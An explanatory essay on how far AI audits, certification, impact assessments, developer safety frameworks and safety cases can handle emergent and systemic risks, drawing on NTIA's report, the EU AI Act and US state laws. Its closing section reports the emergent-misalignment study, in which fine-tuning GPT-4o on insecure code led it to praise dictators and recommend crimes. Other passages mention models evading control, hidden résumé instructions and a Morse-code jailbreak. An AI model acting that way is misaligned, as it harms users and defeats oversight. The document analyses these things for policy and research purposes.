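# Can audits and certification address emergent and systemic risks from AI?

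## Audits, certificates and impact assessments, and the risks they are asked to cover

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) usually rely on audits, certificates and impact assessments to show outsiders that their systems are safe, lawful or fair. An audit is an independent, evidence-based check of a claim, system or organization against a stated standard. A certificate is a formal statement by an outside body that a product, process or organization met a standard on a given date. An impact assessment is a structured forecast, usually made before deployment, of how a system will affect people and what its makers will do about it. Accountants, engineers and planners developed these tools for things whose important properties people already understood, such as financial accounts, pressure vessels and proposed motorways.

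Some risks from AI fit these tools less well. Large models sometimes have abilities that nobody predicted, and some harms arise across many systems at once, or across a whole society, so no single product is to blame. In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US Department of Commerce agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, asked the public whether existing tools can address such risks. It published the request in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal, and received more than 1,400 comments.

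### How each tool works

Suppose a vendor claims that its résumé-screening model does not discriminate by sex. US regulators use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, which says that any group's pass rate should be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. An auditor runs the model on a set of applications, or obtains records of past decisions, and calculates the pass rates for men and women. If 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women pass, the ratio is 0.70, so the model falls short of the 0.80 threshold. The auditor publishes the result in a report that employers considering the model, rejected applicants and regulators can all use. In its Federal Register notice, NTIA pointed to a New York City law that requires bias audits of certain automated hiring tools.

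The example is easy because the auditor has a definite claim, a numerical threshold for passing, and the necessary evidence. Real audits often lack at least one of these. Some auditors get no help from the company and see only the system's inputs and outputs (a "black box" audit), while others have the company's cooperation and substantial access to the model and the processes around it (a "white box" audit). Goodman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, which NTIA issued after reading the comments, also distinguishes audits that only verify a company's claims from audits that apply their own criteria. Verifying claims is simpler because the answer is more often a plain yes or no. Consumer-protection law also already punishes false claims, but a company can pass this kind of audit by claiming little.

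After an independent evaluation of this kind, a certifying body reviews the evidence, decides whether the system met the criteria, and issues a certificate that buyers can rely on without reading the evidence themselves. This is convenient, but buyers learn that the system passed on a certain date and little about how narrowly or under what conditions. Where a government forbids release without a certificate, the certificate works as a licence. Goodman thought it impractical to require certificates for every AI system, and recorded the worry that compulsory ones would protect large companies from new competitors. Auditors and certifiers also need to be checked. In accreditation, a recognized authority confirms that they are competent to do the work.

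Impact assessments usually begin inside the company. IBM suggested to NTIA that anyone deploying an AI system consider what it is for, how many people will use it and in what setting, how heavily they will depend on it, and how much of the decision it automates. Staff turn the answers into a document that lists possible harms and the steps the company will take against them. Managers read it first, and an auditor may later use it as a starting point. Insiders know the system best, but they may judge it more kindly than an outsider would. BSA, a software industry group, told NTIA that firms would make their assessments less thorough if forced to publish them. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, pointed to environmental impact assessments as a model because their rules include public participation from the start.

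Impact assessments extend beyond the product to the people around it, more so than audits or certificates do. But they are forecasts, and can include only the harms that assessors think of.

NTIA observed in the Federal Register that "assessment" often means a company's internal review and "audit" an outside review at one point in time, but that neither term has a standard definition and either can be internal, external or continuous. Here, "audit" refers only to independent evaluations, following Goodman's usage.

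### What "emergent" means

An emergent capability is one that people did not predict before they trained, enlarged or modified a model, or combined it with tools. Researchers use "emergent" in two senses that are easy to confuse.

"Emergence" can mean a sudden jump in ability as models grow. OpenAI's GPT-3 family of language models, from 2020, showed such a jump in three-digit addition. The second-largest model got most of the sums wrong, while the largest, trained in the same way, got most of them right. The word is also used for abilities that nobody foresaw, whether or not they arrived suddenly. In 2022 researchers found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question made existing language models much better at arithmetic word problems, without any change to the models themselves.

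Unexpected abilities are a bigger problem for an auditor than sudden ones. If a skill is already on the auditor's list, the auditor can test each new model for it and will catch a sudden jump in that skill if the test is good. But there is no test or pass mark for an ability that nobody has thought of. The auditor of the résumé model knew to compare men with women because legislators and courts had decided long before that the comparison mattered.

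The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that writes measurement standards, uses "emerge" more loosely, for risks that come from a system's interaction with its surroundings: who operates it, for what purpose, and alongside which other AI systems. NTIA quoted this account in its request. An auditor who examined only the model could miss such a risk even with a complete list of the model's abilities.

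### What "systemic" means

A systemic risk is a risk of harm to a whole market, institution or society. Here there are three meanings to keep apart.

The European Union's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, uses "systemic risk" in a narrow legal sense. The term covers risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models and whose harm can spread at scale. These risks must also be able to affect the EU market significantly, either through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. An example is a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. Under this definition, a single model can carry a systemic risk, so an auditor can at least begin with one model and one company.

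In a correlated failure, many organizations fail in the same way at once because they depend on the same model or method. Suppose a hundred employers license the same screening model, and it misreads résumés laid out in two columns. An applicant with such a résumé loses her chance at all hundred, and she may never learn why. Each employer could still pass the four-fifths test, because the fault is unrelated to sex or race and no single employer's records would show the pattern.

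Diffuse harm builds up from many small effects, none of which is serious or traceable alone. If a chatbot gives fifty million people answers on politics that lean very slightly one way, no single answer is worth a complaint, and an auditor who sampled a few hundred might reasonably call the lean negligible. Together, the answers could still affect a close election. It would be hard to establish whether they had, even afterwards, which is one reason this kind of harm is difficult to address through any procedure that depends on evidence.

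### The question NTIA asked

NTIA's request contained 34 questions about audits, assessments, certificates and related measures. In Question 4, NTIA asked whether such mechanisms can "effectively deal with systemic and/or collective risks of harm". Its examples included the health and safety of workers, the safety of marginalized communities, democracy, human autonomy and "emergent risks". This wording makes emergent risks a kind of systemic or collective risk, and the question defines neither. They are better kept separate because audits can miss them for different reasons. An auditor may not know what to look for when a capability is emergent. If a failure is correlated across systems or a harm is diffuse, the auditor may be examining only one of the systems involved.

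In its Federal Register notice, NTIA reported a concern that some audits are so narrow that they create a "false sense" of assurance. NTIA also conceded that consensus standards may be impossible to create for some features of trustworthy AI. The agency noted that when several companies share responsibility for a system, with one training the model and another adapting it for use, an auditor must first decide whose data, models and decisions to examine.

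About 1,250 of the comments came from individuals and about 175 from organizations, nearly half of which were companies or trade associations. Close to half of the individuals were alarmed that developers were training models on copyrighted work without consent or payment, and most did not write about Question 4. But the Center for American Progress (2023), a left-leaning think tank, called it perhaps the most important question in the request.

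### From information to consequences

The report appeared in March 2024, with the law professor Ellen Goodman as principal author. Its central idea is that accountability is a chain that begins with information. A developer documents how it built and tested a system, discloses some of this, and gives outsiders access to the rest. Independent evaluators then use the information to audit the system or to red-team it, which means deliberately trying to make it misbehave. A regulator or court may impose consequences based on their findings, or customers may take their business elsewhere. Goodman is clear that no link is enough alone. Disclosing training data does not by itself make a developer accountable to anyone, and an audit changes little if nobody acts on it.

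NTIA's chain describes well how to hold one company to account for one product, but it fits the harder cases less well. The diagram starts from a single "system or model" and ends with consequences that someone has to bear. With the two-column résumés, there is at least a common vendor to pursue, if anybody notices the pattern. If the slant in political answers came from a dozen chatbots by different developers, each slightly biased and within the law, it is unclear whom a court or regulator would hold responsible.

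Goodman and the NTIA staff made eight recommendations to the federal government. Three concerned guidance: guidelines for audits and auditors, better standard disclosures, and work on how liability law applies to AI. Two concerned support, one for giving evaluators money, people, computing power and datasets, and the other for research into better tests. The last three, on requirements, were that agencies require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk systems where needed, that the government build its capacity to deal with risks that cross sectors, and that it require its suppliers and grantees to adopt sound practices for the AI they use in government work.

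Goodman rejected a purely voluntary approach and wanted some measures to be mandatory in proportion to risk. She accepted that there were too few auditors and too few settled methods to require audits of every high-risk system immediately, and suggested that requirements might need to start later. She also thought the requirements would help the auditing profession mature.

Emergent risks come up mainly in the discussion of timing. Goodman acknowledged that developers cannot identify every risk before deployment, and that general-purpose models are especially hard to evaluate because their uses are so varied and unpredictable. She held that some models should stay off the market until independent evaluators have examined them. She also said a good audit includes checking whether the company has adequate controls to remedy new risks as they appear. This is sensible because an auditor can examine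 a company's procedure for handling surprises without knowing what they will be. The accounting firm PwC similarly listed information on a company's controls for detecting "emergent properties and bugs" among the documents an auditor needs. Neither proposal gives the auditor a way to find unknown abilities. The report is noncommittal about the most severe risks, and describes proposals to license the most capable models as a way of addressing "alleged catastrophic risks".

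The recommendation on capacity across sectors comes closest to addressing systemic risk. Goodman proposed a national registry of high-risk AI deployments, a database of incidents in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, and a registry of audits. With these records, a government looking across the economy could notice that a hundred employers were using the same model, or that the same fault kept appearing in unrelated places. An auditor inside one company could not. But a risk that crosses sectors is not always systemic. The same faulty product can hurt people one at a time in hospitals and in banks, and ordinary audits of the product might catch that.

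The report had no legal force, and much of it built on an executive order on AI that President Biden had signed in October 2023. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, the day he took over from the administration most likely to carry out the report's recommendations. Goodman had wanted Congress to fund the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. By 2026 the argument over compulsory outside evaluation had moved to bills in Congress.

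People who address Question 4 still give much the same answers that NTIA received in 2023. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) replied that companies have strong incentives of their own, and favoured a flexible voluntary framework. That argument is more persuasive for harms that also hurt the company than for harms spread so thinly that no customer leaves over them. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that was then testing models for dangerous capabilities, wanted auditors to have enough access to do whatever a thief could do with a stolen model, and cited the New York Federal Reserve's practice of placing a team inside each major bank. A later scheme of AI Assurance Levels grades audits by how much the auditor can verify. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, thought audits useful but partial, because an auditor who examines a system before release may not see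 how it behaves once people use it in a particular setting. Goodman broadly shares that position. The harshest answer is that audits give false comfort. Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, three groups critical of the large technology companies, argued that regimes built mainly on auditing tend in practice to strengthen the industry's leaders and weaken regulators. Other critics have extended this argument to say that audits crowd out structural regulation. Goodman had helped to coin the term "audit-washing" for a milder version of the problem, the use of weak audit criteria to make a system look better than it is.

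## The standard an audit checks against

An auditor's finding states a requirement, what the auditor saw, and the gap between them. Without the four-fifths rule, the auditor of the résumé-screening model would have had a ratio but no requirement to compare it with.

No rule has been written for an unforeseen ability, and better auditors cannot change that. But standards differ in what they cover, and some accommodate surprises better than others. An auditor may check how a company manages its AI work, whether a product meets technical requirements, whether a developer has followed its own published rules, or whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

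### Certifying how a company is run

The best-known standard for managing AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023. To be certified, a company must adopt an AI policy, put named people in charge of it, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, choose controls, and check periodically that the controls work. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company may leave some out if it gives reasons. It also decides which parts of its business the certificate will cover. An outside certifier then reads the records, interviews staff and checks whether the company follows its documented system. Certificates usually last three years, with a shorter visit each year.

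The certificate covers a management process. The standard doesn't set a minimum accuracy for models or list abilities they must not have, and a certifier can finish the audit without running a model. Two companies could hold the same certificate, one for a spam filter and the other for a model that can find unknown flaws in banking software.

The standard still helps somewhat against surprises. A certifier can catch a developer that has nobody responsible for odd results, or one whose staff logged a strange test result in March and had not looked into it by September. But the certifier works from the developer's records, which don't include model abilities the developer never noticed.

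### Certifying the product

The European Union's AI Act regulates some AI systems roughly as European law regulates lifts and toys. A system counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or if people use it in one of eight listed areas, including hiring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Before selling such a system, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality and accuracy.

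Most of the listed areas do not require an outside inspector. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, an annotated edition of the rule, only providers of biometric systems in these areas may need a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a member state. Even they can assess themselves if they have fully applied the official technical standards. In the other seven areas, including hiring, the provider assesses itself. AI inside products covered by their own safety law goes through whatever assessment that law requires. The Commission can bring notified bodies into the seven areas later, but must first consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies.

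*Annex VI* to the Act sets out what self-assessment involves. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation to judge whether the system meets the requirements, and verifies that its design process and its plans for monitoring after sale match the documentation. These steps may be worth doing, but they are not an audit in the sense used here because nobody independent takes part.

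An outside assessor would not necessarily catch an unforeseen ability either, because of how the requirements are worded. The European Commission's *Article 9*, on risk management, requires providers to identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" of using the system for its intended purpose, and to test the system against metrics and thresholds they defined beforehand. A provider therefore breaks no rule by missing a danger it could not reasonably have foreseen. Providers must also evaluate other risks that show up in data collected after the system goes on sale, and the whole process repeats throughout the system's life. A danger found this way is a known risk in the next round, but people are already using the product when it is found.

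Article 9 also covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A vendor could fix software that misreads two-column résumés, but it could do much less about a hundred employers relying on the same software, so that dependence probably falls outside the article.

Providers are supposed to get the detail from harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The Act presumes that a system built to a harmonised standard meets the matching legal requirement. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the documents in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. In 2026 European legislators amended the Act,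 partly because the standards were late, and postponed the high-risk rules. The rules for the eight listed areas now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028.

By October 2026 one harmonised standard existed, EN 18286. The standards bodies published it in July, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation. It covers quality management systems, so the only finished part of Europe's product regime for AI is another standard for how a company is run. The standard that bears most directly on unforeseen dangers, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was still a draft out for comment in May.

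Standards for general-purpose models, the kind most likely to have abilities nobody predicted, are further behind. As of October the Commission had not even requested them, and was pointing developers to a voluntary Code of Practice instead.

### Holding developers to their own rules

In the United States, state laws hold frontier developers mainly to safety frameworks that the developers write themselves. A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for identifying, measuring and limiting severe risks from its models. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring one. All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and put the heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

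California's law, SB 53, came first. As reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it requires large developers to write and publish a framework describing their approach to ten topics, including how they set the thresholds at which a model's abilities count as dangerous and how they use third parties to assess risks. The law sets no thresholds of its own and does not require anyone to hire a third party. On a literal reading, a developer could comply by writing that it seldom uses third parties. The law gets its force from also requiring developers to do what their frameworks say and forbidding materially false or misleading statements about having done it.

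New York's RAISE Act similarly requires large developers to publish frameworks and follow them, as the law firm Davis Polk explains. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from another firm, notes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules.

Of the three laws, only Illinois's SB 315 requires an outside audit. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) consider this a significant step beyond the other two states. The table draws on a comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

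| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 27 March 2026 (final version) | 6 July 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
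| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In early December 2026 only California's law is in force. New York has opened registration for large developers, and on 17 November its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the state's law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The first compulsory audits in Illinois are more than a year away.

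Under SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted copies of what the developer has published. In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks, explain any material departures, and assess the company's internal controls. Any recommendations concern how the developer could comply better. The auditor does not have to judge whether the developer's thresholds are sensible or whether its list of dangers is long enough.

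OpenAI proposed much the same audit for federal law in a June 2026 blueprint. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objected that such an audit tests whether the developer complies with its own framework, but not whether its public reports are complete or its redactions justified. Illinois seems slightly better on redactions, because the section that the auditor checks requires them to be necessary, and the auditor can see the redacted text.

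The definition of catastrophic risk that all three laws share is a bigger obstacle. It covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. This definition excludes many emergent risks, because they are not foreseeable, and all diffuse harm, because it does not occur in a single incident.

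California's legislators did anticipate surprises, but they addressed them outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The preamble justifies incident reporting partly by the need to respond if "advanced capabilities emerge". The law also requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions of "frontier" models and developers every year, but not its definition of catastrophic risk.

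### Judging the risk that remains

An assessor could also apply an outcome standard and decide directly whether the risk that remains after all the tests and safeguards is acceptable. The FRONTIER Act, a 2026 federal bill, includes a benefit and risk test of this kind. Article 9 of the AI Act similarly requires the remaining risk of a high-risk system to be "judged to be acceptable", though in most of the listed areas the provider makes that judgment.

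The advantage of an outcome standard over the other standards is that an assessor can fail a model for a reason nobody had thought of when the standard was written, even if the developer followed its procedures. But the assessor still has to identify that reason, and the standard doesn't help with that.

Random sampling provides only limited evidence that a model is safe. Suppose an assessor examines 3,000 randomly chosen uses of a model and finds no serious harm. By a statistical rule of thumb, the assessor can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of serious harm is below three divided by the number of cases, or 1 in 1,000. If people use the model ten million times a day, that could still mean up to 10,000 harmful uses daily. The calculation also assumes that future use will resemble the sample, but people looking for a way to misuse a model do not behave like a random sample of its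 users.

Khan also notes that the field has no agreed methods for measuring several of the risks that legislators care about most. Her examples include loss of control, recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up the development of AI), and even abilities related to cyberattacks and biological weapons. Without a shared scale, two competent assessors could disagree about whether the same model's risk is acceptable. A developer that failed an audit could reasonably complain that it had no way to know what would pass.

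### Safety cases and unknown hazards

A safety case can make such judgements easier to argue about. Engineers developed the method in fields such as nuclear power, railways and military aviation. A safety case consists of a claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use, an argument for that claim, and evidence for each step of the argument. For the résumé model, the claim might be that the model is safe for ranking applicants to office jobs. The developer might argue that it could do harm only by ranking people unfairly, leaking their personal data, or obeying instructions that an applicant had hidden in a résumé, and then offer evidence that each of these is rare. A reviewer can dispute the evidence or argue that the model could also do harm in other ways.

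If a developer's safety case argues that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities, the argument depends on a complete list of those abilities. The safety case doesn't cover hazards that nobody has identified yet, because they are missing from the list.

A developer can instead argue that its model has little means of causing harm. Suppose the résumé model runs on a closed network and can output only a whole number from 1 to 100. It may know a great deal of chemistry that nobody has tested, but it has hardly any way to pass this on to someone who wants to make a poison. This argument holds even for abilities that nobody has thought of, because it depends on what the model can reach, not what it knows. It is probably the best answer to emergent capabilities that any of these standards offers. But it works best for narrow products. Customers pay for a general assistant because it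 will write anything, run code and use other software, so a developer that closed off those channels would remove most of what they pay for.

Experience in military aviation suggests some caution about safety cases. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all fourteen people on board. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod fleet in the years before, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case had missed the key dangers. He blamed this partly on a widespread assumption that an aircraft with thirty years of service must be safe anyway. The hazard was physical, fuel close to a very hot pipe, in a design that engineers had known for decades, whereas developers of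 a new AI model know far less about what is inside it.

A safety case does at least let people see which step of the argument a surprising discovery contradicts, because the developer has written each step down. This makes it harder to keep repeating the conclusion as though nothing had happened.

### One model, four standards

Suppose a developer trains a model partly on engineering manuals and utilities' accident reports. Nobody at the company realizes that the model can work out, from public data, a sequence of faults that would wreck a region's largest transformers and leave the region without electricity for months. The model would output this sequence if a user asked in the right way, but no tester has done so. The developer sells the model as a general assistant and, in Europe, also as the core of a résumé-screening product.

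The ISO/IEC 42001 certifier visits, reads the risk register and interviews the head of safety. The certifier then reports that one review was two months late and recommends granting the certificate.

For the European product, the developer carries out its own conformity assessment under the high-risk rules. It compares error rates across groups of applicants, finds them within the limits it had set, and declares that the product conforms. The assessment does not cover electricity grids, because the product's intended purpose is to rank job applicants. The general assistant does not go through this procedure.

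The Illinois auditor confirms that the developer ran every test in its framework, including those for biological weapons and autonomous hacking, and that the results were below the framework's thresholds. The auditor reports that the developer substantially complied.

The assessor applying an outcome standard reads a long safety case and commissions some extra tests. If the team includes a suspicious grid engineer, it may find the ability. More probably, the team misses it, and the assessor reports that the remaining risk is acceptable on the available evidence.

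So the model most likely passes all four assessments, and none of the assessors has done the job badly. The standards differ more once somebody discovers the ability. At the next yearly visit, the ISO certifier can check that the company recorded the discovery and acted on it. The assessment of the résumé product probably stands, since the discovery has little to do with hiring. In Illinois the ability may not count as a catastrophic risk, because a human saboteur who follows a model's advice is not building one of the listed weapons, and the model is neither acting without oversight nor evading anyone's control. The developer could add electricity grids to its framework, but the definition would not require it to. Only the assessor with an outcome standard could fail the model because of the discovery alone, assuming the law allowed the case to be reopened.

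### Who should write the exam

Critics of safety frameworks say that developers set the standards they are judged against. The state laws give this criticism considerable support. The developer chooses its own thresholds, and if a new model is about to cross one, it can change the framework, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Specific promises are easier to break, so a careful lawyer will prefer vague ones. An annual audit against those promises gives the company another reason to keep them vague.

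Defenders reply that fixed rules go out of date faster than legislators can replace them, while a developer can revise its framework in an afternoon. Europe's experience supports them too. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act was organized around particular uses of AI, and the Council and Parliament had to add a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. The technical standards were then so late that legislators postponed the law's deadlines.

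The European delays are weaker evidence than they look. The standards bodies were late with rules on fairly familiar matters, such as quality management and risk management in hiring software, which mostly shows that large committees are slow. A smaller public body with its own technical staff might update a list of required tests every few months. Khan sees a risk in that too, because a body that can revise its standards freely is always open to influence from whoever knows most about the technology, at present the developers. If the standards are binding, American administrative law requires public notice, comment and reasons for each change, which slows revision but makes capture harder. OpenAI's blueprint would have a federal agency develop its measurement methods with the developers, and Khan argues that whoever defines the measurements largely decides what counts as dangerous.

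Companies also shape standards written by committee. Industry supplies most of the experts who write Europe's AI standards, which the Commission defends on the ground that the work is highly technical. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), from 27 November, shows that the Ombudsman still has concerns about the process. Still, a common standard has one clear advantage, because no single developer can relax it just before a launch.

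For known dangers, this seems to favour a fixed minimum. Legislators could let developers keep their own frameworks but set some tests and thresholds that apply to everyone, and require an outside body to approve any loosening. For unknown dangers, who writes the list matters much less, because the danger is not on it, and a standard can only prescribe conduct. It could require outside experts to spend a set number of hours on open-ended searching before release, and require the developer to halt and reassess the risks whenever a model does something the developer had said it could not do. An auditor could check both from the records, although a developer could log the required hours and still have searched in the wrong places.

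## Testing for capabilities nobody predicted

Tests of what a model can do are better at showing that it has an ability than that it lacks one. If a grid engineer on the outcome assessor's team asks the right question and the model outputs the sequence of faults, that is close to proof that it has the ability. If the team gets no such answer in a month, the model may lack the ability, or the team may have asked badly, so the strength of this evidence depends on how hard and how well the team looked.

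*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, says current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or ...". Its example is a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after the system was released. Testing requests in Morse code would have taken little effort, but testers would have had to think of doing it.

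### The dispute over sudden jumps

Much of the worry about unpredictable abilities goes back to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), in which Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. They listed dozens of examples besides three-digit addition, and one shows that experts can misread a failure. In the Word in Context test, a model has to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at its largest size, 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without any major change of design.

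In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers. A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word. Suppose the chance *p* of getting each token right rises smoothly as models grow. If a model scores only when it gets *L* tokens right in a row, and its errors are independent, its chance of scoring is *p*^*L*.

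A model that gets each step of a 20-step task right 90 per cent of the time has about a 12 per cent chance of completing the task (0.90²⁰). At 99 per cent per step, the chance is about 82 per cent (0.99²⁰), so a gain of nine percentage points per step makes success nearly seven times as likely. A model that gets each step right 70 per cent of the time completes the task about once in 1,250 attempts. It would very probably score zero on a test of 100 such tasks, and the testers might report that it lacked the ability altogether.

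Schaeffer and his co-authors used the GPT-3 family's arithmetic to test whether sudden jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jump became a smooth curve. When they still required the whole answer to be right but added many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. They also produced apparent emergence in small image-processing networks by using all-or-nothing scoring. They noted that their results did not rule out real emergence.

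Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. In six of their examples, a smoother measure was already improving while the ordinary score stayed flat, but they noted that this did not tell them at what model size the ordinary score would start to rise sharply. Some jumps also appear under smoother measures. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tracked models' performance on two large multiple-choice exams over the course of training. They scored the probability the models gave to the correct answer, as well as whether the answers were right or wrong. Under every score, performance stayed flat until the model's loss, its average error in predicting text, fell below a certain level, after which performance climbed.

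Even where the mirage argument is right, it offers an auditor only limited comfort, because many of the worst harms are all-or-nothing. A saboteur whose plan fails at step 14 of 20 causes no blackout. The all-or-nothing score therefore tracks the danger, and it really does rise sharply. Partial credit gives useful warning when an auditor already knows the task, can break it into steps and can tell whether each step is right. For the attack on the region's transformers, the auditor would need to have worked out the attack beforehand.

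### How well anyone can forecast abilities

Developers can forecast loss fairly well. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that the usual smooth relationship between a model's size, its data and its loss holds even in models of 4 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than commercial ones. Earlier researchers had missed it because small models are very sensitive to their training settings. The trend was invisible when the team tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, but accurate when they tried 256. Small errors still compounded when the team extended the curve to much larger models.

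The risks come from a model's particular abilities, though, and predicting these from its loss is less reliable than predicting the loss itself. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39 per cent). On the others, as loss fell, performance got worse, rose and then dropped, jumped, or showed no clear trend. Seemingly harmless details also affected the results. On one test of common sense, performance went up and down in one research group's models but followed a clean trend in another's, although both groups had trained on some of the same text. Lourie, Hu and Cho acknowledge that better methods may eventually solve some of these problems.

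Other results look more encouraging. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a correlation of about −0.95 between loss per character and test scores, across 31 models and 12 benchmarks. This is compatible with the 39 per cent figure, because loss may predict a model's overall capability well even if performance on many single tasks doesn't follow the overall trend. Auditors are usually worried about a single task.

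*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines a question closer to a regulator's, which is how well somebody could get a model to perform given the computing power that went into it. For each level of computing power, the paper estimates a limit that 98 per cent of models should score below, then checks it against later models. On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models below the limit was within two percentage points of 98 per cent. In mathematics the limit kept rising, as newer models scored higher with the same computing power. This is a problem for laws that define frontier models by a fixed amount of computation, such as the 10²⁶ operations in the three state laws. If dangerous skills behave like mathematics, models just under the threshold will become more capable each year.

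Whether a model acquires a capability can also depend partly on luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times on the same task, changing only the random seed that sets a model's starting values and the order of its data. On long additions, the runs split into a group that had learned the method and a group that had not. The chance of learning the method rose gradually with model size, but anyone who trained a single model at each size would have seen a sudden jump. The split remained when they used a continuous score. They found the same pattern in an existing language model with half a billion parameters, after randomizing its last layers 80 times and retraining each copy.

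In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared ten training runs at each of five small model sizes. The same skill appeared abruptly at a different point in each run, and in some of the smallest models it never appeared. They then took attention patterns, which govern what earlier text a model draws on, from a model that had just acquired a skill and imposed them on the version saved just before. This recovered most of the missing performance, so a model can fail a test that it would pass after one small change.

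A developer normally trains its largest model once, so even a good forecast based on smaller models can give only a probability that the large one will have a given skill.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports the most optimistic result so far, a separate forecast for each training run of when a skill would appear. The skill was induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. In 30 identically configured small models, the researchers watched for an internal component that induction depends on. The moment it formed predicted almost perfectly when the skill would appear (a rank correlation of 0.977), typically with a warning of about 15 per cent of the training run. The researchers then tried to make the method fail by using an artificial language in which the component was useful for something else. The method wrongly predicted induction in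 all ten runs where it could not develop, and they had to add a second sign to fix this. They limit their claim to named abilities with known precursors, in small models.

The other forecasts of particular skills likewise depend on somebody having named the skill first.

### When narrow training changes conduct everywhere

An auditor also has to worry about a model's behaviour, which can change unexpectedly too. In 2025 Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training (fine-tuning) on 6,000 examples of computer code with security holes. The model then began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as praising dictators or recommending crimes. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's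 team had selected, and 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. When the team presented the same faulty code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

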